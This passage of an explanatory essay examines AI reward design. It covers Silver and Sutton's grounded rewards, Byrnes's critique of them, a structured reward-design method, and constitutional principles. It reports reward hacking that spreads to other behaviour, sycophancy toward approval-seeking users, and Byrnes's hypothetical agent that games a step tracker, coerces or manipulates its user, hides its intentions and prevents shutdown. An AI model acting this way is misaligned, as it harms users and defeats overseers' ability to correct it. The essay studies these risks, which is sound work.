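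Larger models were safer in one setting and less safe in another. The study measured how much more harmfully each model treated the approval-seeking users than the others. This difference shrank with model size (a correlation of −0.84) when the AI acted as a therapist and its instructions described the user's character. It grew with model size (+0.81) when the AI was a general assistant and had to infer what the user wanted from their writing style. A likely reason is that larger models are better at noticing who wants approval. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would cause harm, although a test for sycophancy did in the general-assistant setting. The users were all simulated, and 11 models are a small sample.

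Reward hacking means scoring highly on a reward without doing what its designer wanted, and it can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Eshuijs and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat in the kind of training environments that companies use also behaved worse on safety tests and in realistic tasks unrelated to the original cheating. More varied safety training helped to prevent this, as did "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable there, so that it does not learn to cheat in general. If a narrow flaw in a reward can change a model's behaviour more widely, developers cannot judge a reward only by the behaviour it directly encourages.

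### Rewards from the world

One response to the weaknesses of human ratings is to reward an AI for results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object that a rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert may approve a cake recipe that turns out badly, or reject a good one because it looks odd. An AI trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies that its raters do not appreciate.

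Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an AI's actions. For example, a person who ate a cake could say whether it was tasty. A health assistant could get its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor from exam results. Their list of possible signals includes profit and carbon dioxide levels, but also hunger, pleasure and pain, so an AI with grounded rewards could still have evolved rewards in its objective.

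No single measurement would suit every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that can change. A user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would choose and combine the relevant measurements. It would then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user said they were. Silver and Sutton argue that in the thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, signs of human concern would change the reward before the AI got very far. They accept that this does not guarantee alignment, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene in the actions of an AI that works independently for months. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes as using reinforcement learning with no human data.

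Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way, but argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the plan for controlling it would fail. A fitness assistant could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. If it were powerful enough, it could force the user to exercise without end and stop anyone from switching it off. An AI tutor could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the AI a reason to manipulate or threaten the user into reporting satisfaction.

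Silver and Sutton would answer that the reward function can change when this starts to happen. Byrnes replies that if every available combination of measurements would lead a powerful AI to do something terrible, choosing cleverly between them does not help. He also thinks that corrections may come too late. Developers now fix a badly behaved AI by switching it off, changing the reward and training it again. He expects this to keep working and remain profitable until an AI can plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide its intentions.

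Byrnes's examples do not prove that every combination is dangerous, and they assume an AI that tries to maximise its reward. Turner's argument suggests that a trained AI might instead come to care about the user's health and ignore the tracker. But this case falls under Byrnes's second objection, that an agent's learned values can differ from its reward in ways nobody intended. Turner's argument is a reason to doubt that the AI would seek high tracker readings, but it does not show that the AI would care about the user.

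The fitness assistant would have less reason to seize control if its goals extended only an hour ahead. Byrnes notes that it would also lose the capacity for long-term planning, which Silver and Sutton consider a main attraction of their approach.

### Deriving rewards from objectives

Choosing measurements more carefully might make them harder to game. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure for people who are not experts. The designer first lists objectives in ordinary language and then asks why each one matters, which guards against rewarding a means as if it were an end. Someone designing a self-driving taxi might write "avoid traffic" and then realise that their aim is to save time. The reward should then depend on how long the trip takes, because a taxi rewarded for avoiding traffic might take a long detour on empty roads.

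The designer next finds something measurable for each basic objective, such as minutes, dollars or a passenger's satisfaction. Some measurements are redundant because others cause them, and an algorithm picks the cheapest set that covers everything. The reward is a weighted sum of the measurements that remain, and people set the weights by choosing between imaginary trips. A passenger who would pay $4 but not $8 to arrive ten minutes sooner values a minute at 40 cents or more but less than 80. The designer should next ask about $6, since either answer halves the range.

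With this method, a designer can see what the AI's reward depends on, which is very hard to do with a reward model trained on thousands of ratings. But the measurements are still substitutes for the designer's goals. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measure for avoiding collisions, yet a taxi that rightly brakes hard to avoid a child also has a high peak acceleration. They recommend using several measures, so that an AI could satisfy all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants. The method also skips questions that earlier answers have settled, so it would not detect that a passenger had changed their mind.

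Most people can name the few objectives of a taxi ride. Deciding what to measure would be much harder when someone asks an AI whether to apologise to a friend. If the designer simply measured the user's satisfaction, flattery would again be a problem.

### Written principles

For open-ended conversation, another option is to write down how the AI should behave. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers against written principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings. Shapira and colleagues think their results support feedback from explicit rules, because a rule such as "correct the user's mistakes politely" does not depend on whether a rater enjoyed the correction.

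A rule has little effect if training rewards something else. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published principles, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update. An AI judge may also share the raters' bias if it learned from human ratings.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives reasons as well as instructions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested on older Claude models whether training on reasons as well as instructions carries over to unfamiliar situations. After a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, it almost stopped misbehaving in a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved a model's results on the test but not in separate audits. This is some evidence that models learn more from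 reasons than from examples of the right choice.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote more cautiously in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since a method can work better than the alternatives and still fail in many situations.

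People write these principles, and the models learn what the words mean from human writing. Evolved motives therefore indirectly influence an AI's principles, as they influence everything else people write about how to live. But while a rating records how someone reacts to an answer, a written principle can express what people think of their own reactions, including a judgement that goes against an evolved reward. A person who enjoys flattery may still want honest advice, and may write "do not flatter me" for the same kind of reason that the would-be hiker gave up sweet drinks.

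A set of principles can still contain prejudices its writers never questioned, and an evolutionary debunking argument could apply to those prejudices. A few employees of one company may also have less varied views than thousands of raters. However, other people can read the principles and object to them, which is much harder with the preferences hidden in a reward model.

### From language models to future agents

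Many people find today's chatbots helpful and considerate, and may take this as a sign that later systems will be too. Byrnes accepts their behaviour as evidence about language models. A model trained to predict human writing uses those predictions directly when it writes, so it tends to do what a human writer would have done, and most people are not ruthless.

Byrnes thinks an agent that learns mainly by reinforcement would use what it observes differently from the way people do. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if it wants ice cream, but it does not acquire the man's wish to wait his turn. People often pick up such wishes from those they admire, which Byrnes attributes to their innate social drives. An agent without those drives could understand politeness perfectly and be polite only when that helped it get what it wanted.

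Eshuijs and colleagues provide some support for the idea that a model's starting point matters. In their experiments, a model learned only from its own answers, so training could not reinforce a harmful answer that it never gave. This protected models to some extent, and training on answers from other sources removed the protection. An agent that starts with no human data would have no considerate habits to protect it. Current systems fall between these cases, because developers train them first on human text and then increasingly by reinforcement. Researchers don't yet know how long the effects of the text last as reinforcement increases, but they can study this in existing models.

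The evidence about flattery may apply more widely than the evidence about kindness. Shapira's equations are not specific to language, so they would hold for any agent whose training favours actions that people rate highly. The bias comes from the raters, who will be human whatever they are rating. But the equations also show that such training works by making some of an agent's existing behaviours more common. Today's models please people mostly by agreeing with and praising them. A more capable agent would have other ways to earn a high rating, possibly including some that no language model has used and no tester has thought of.
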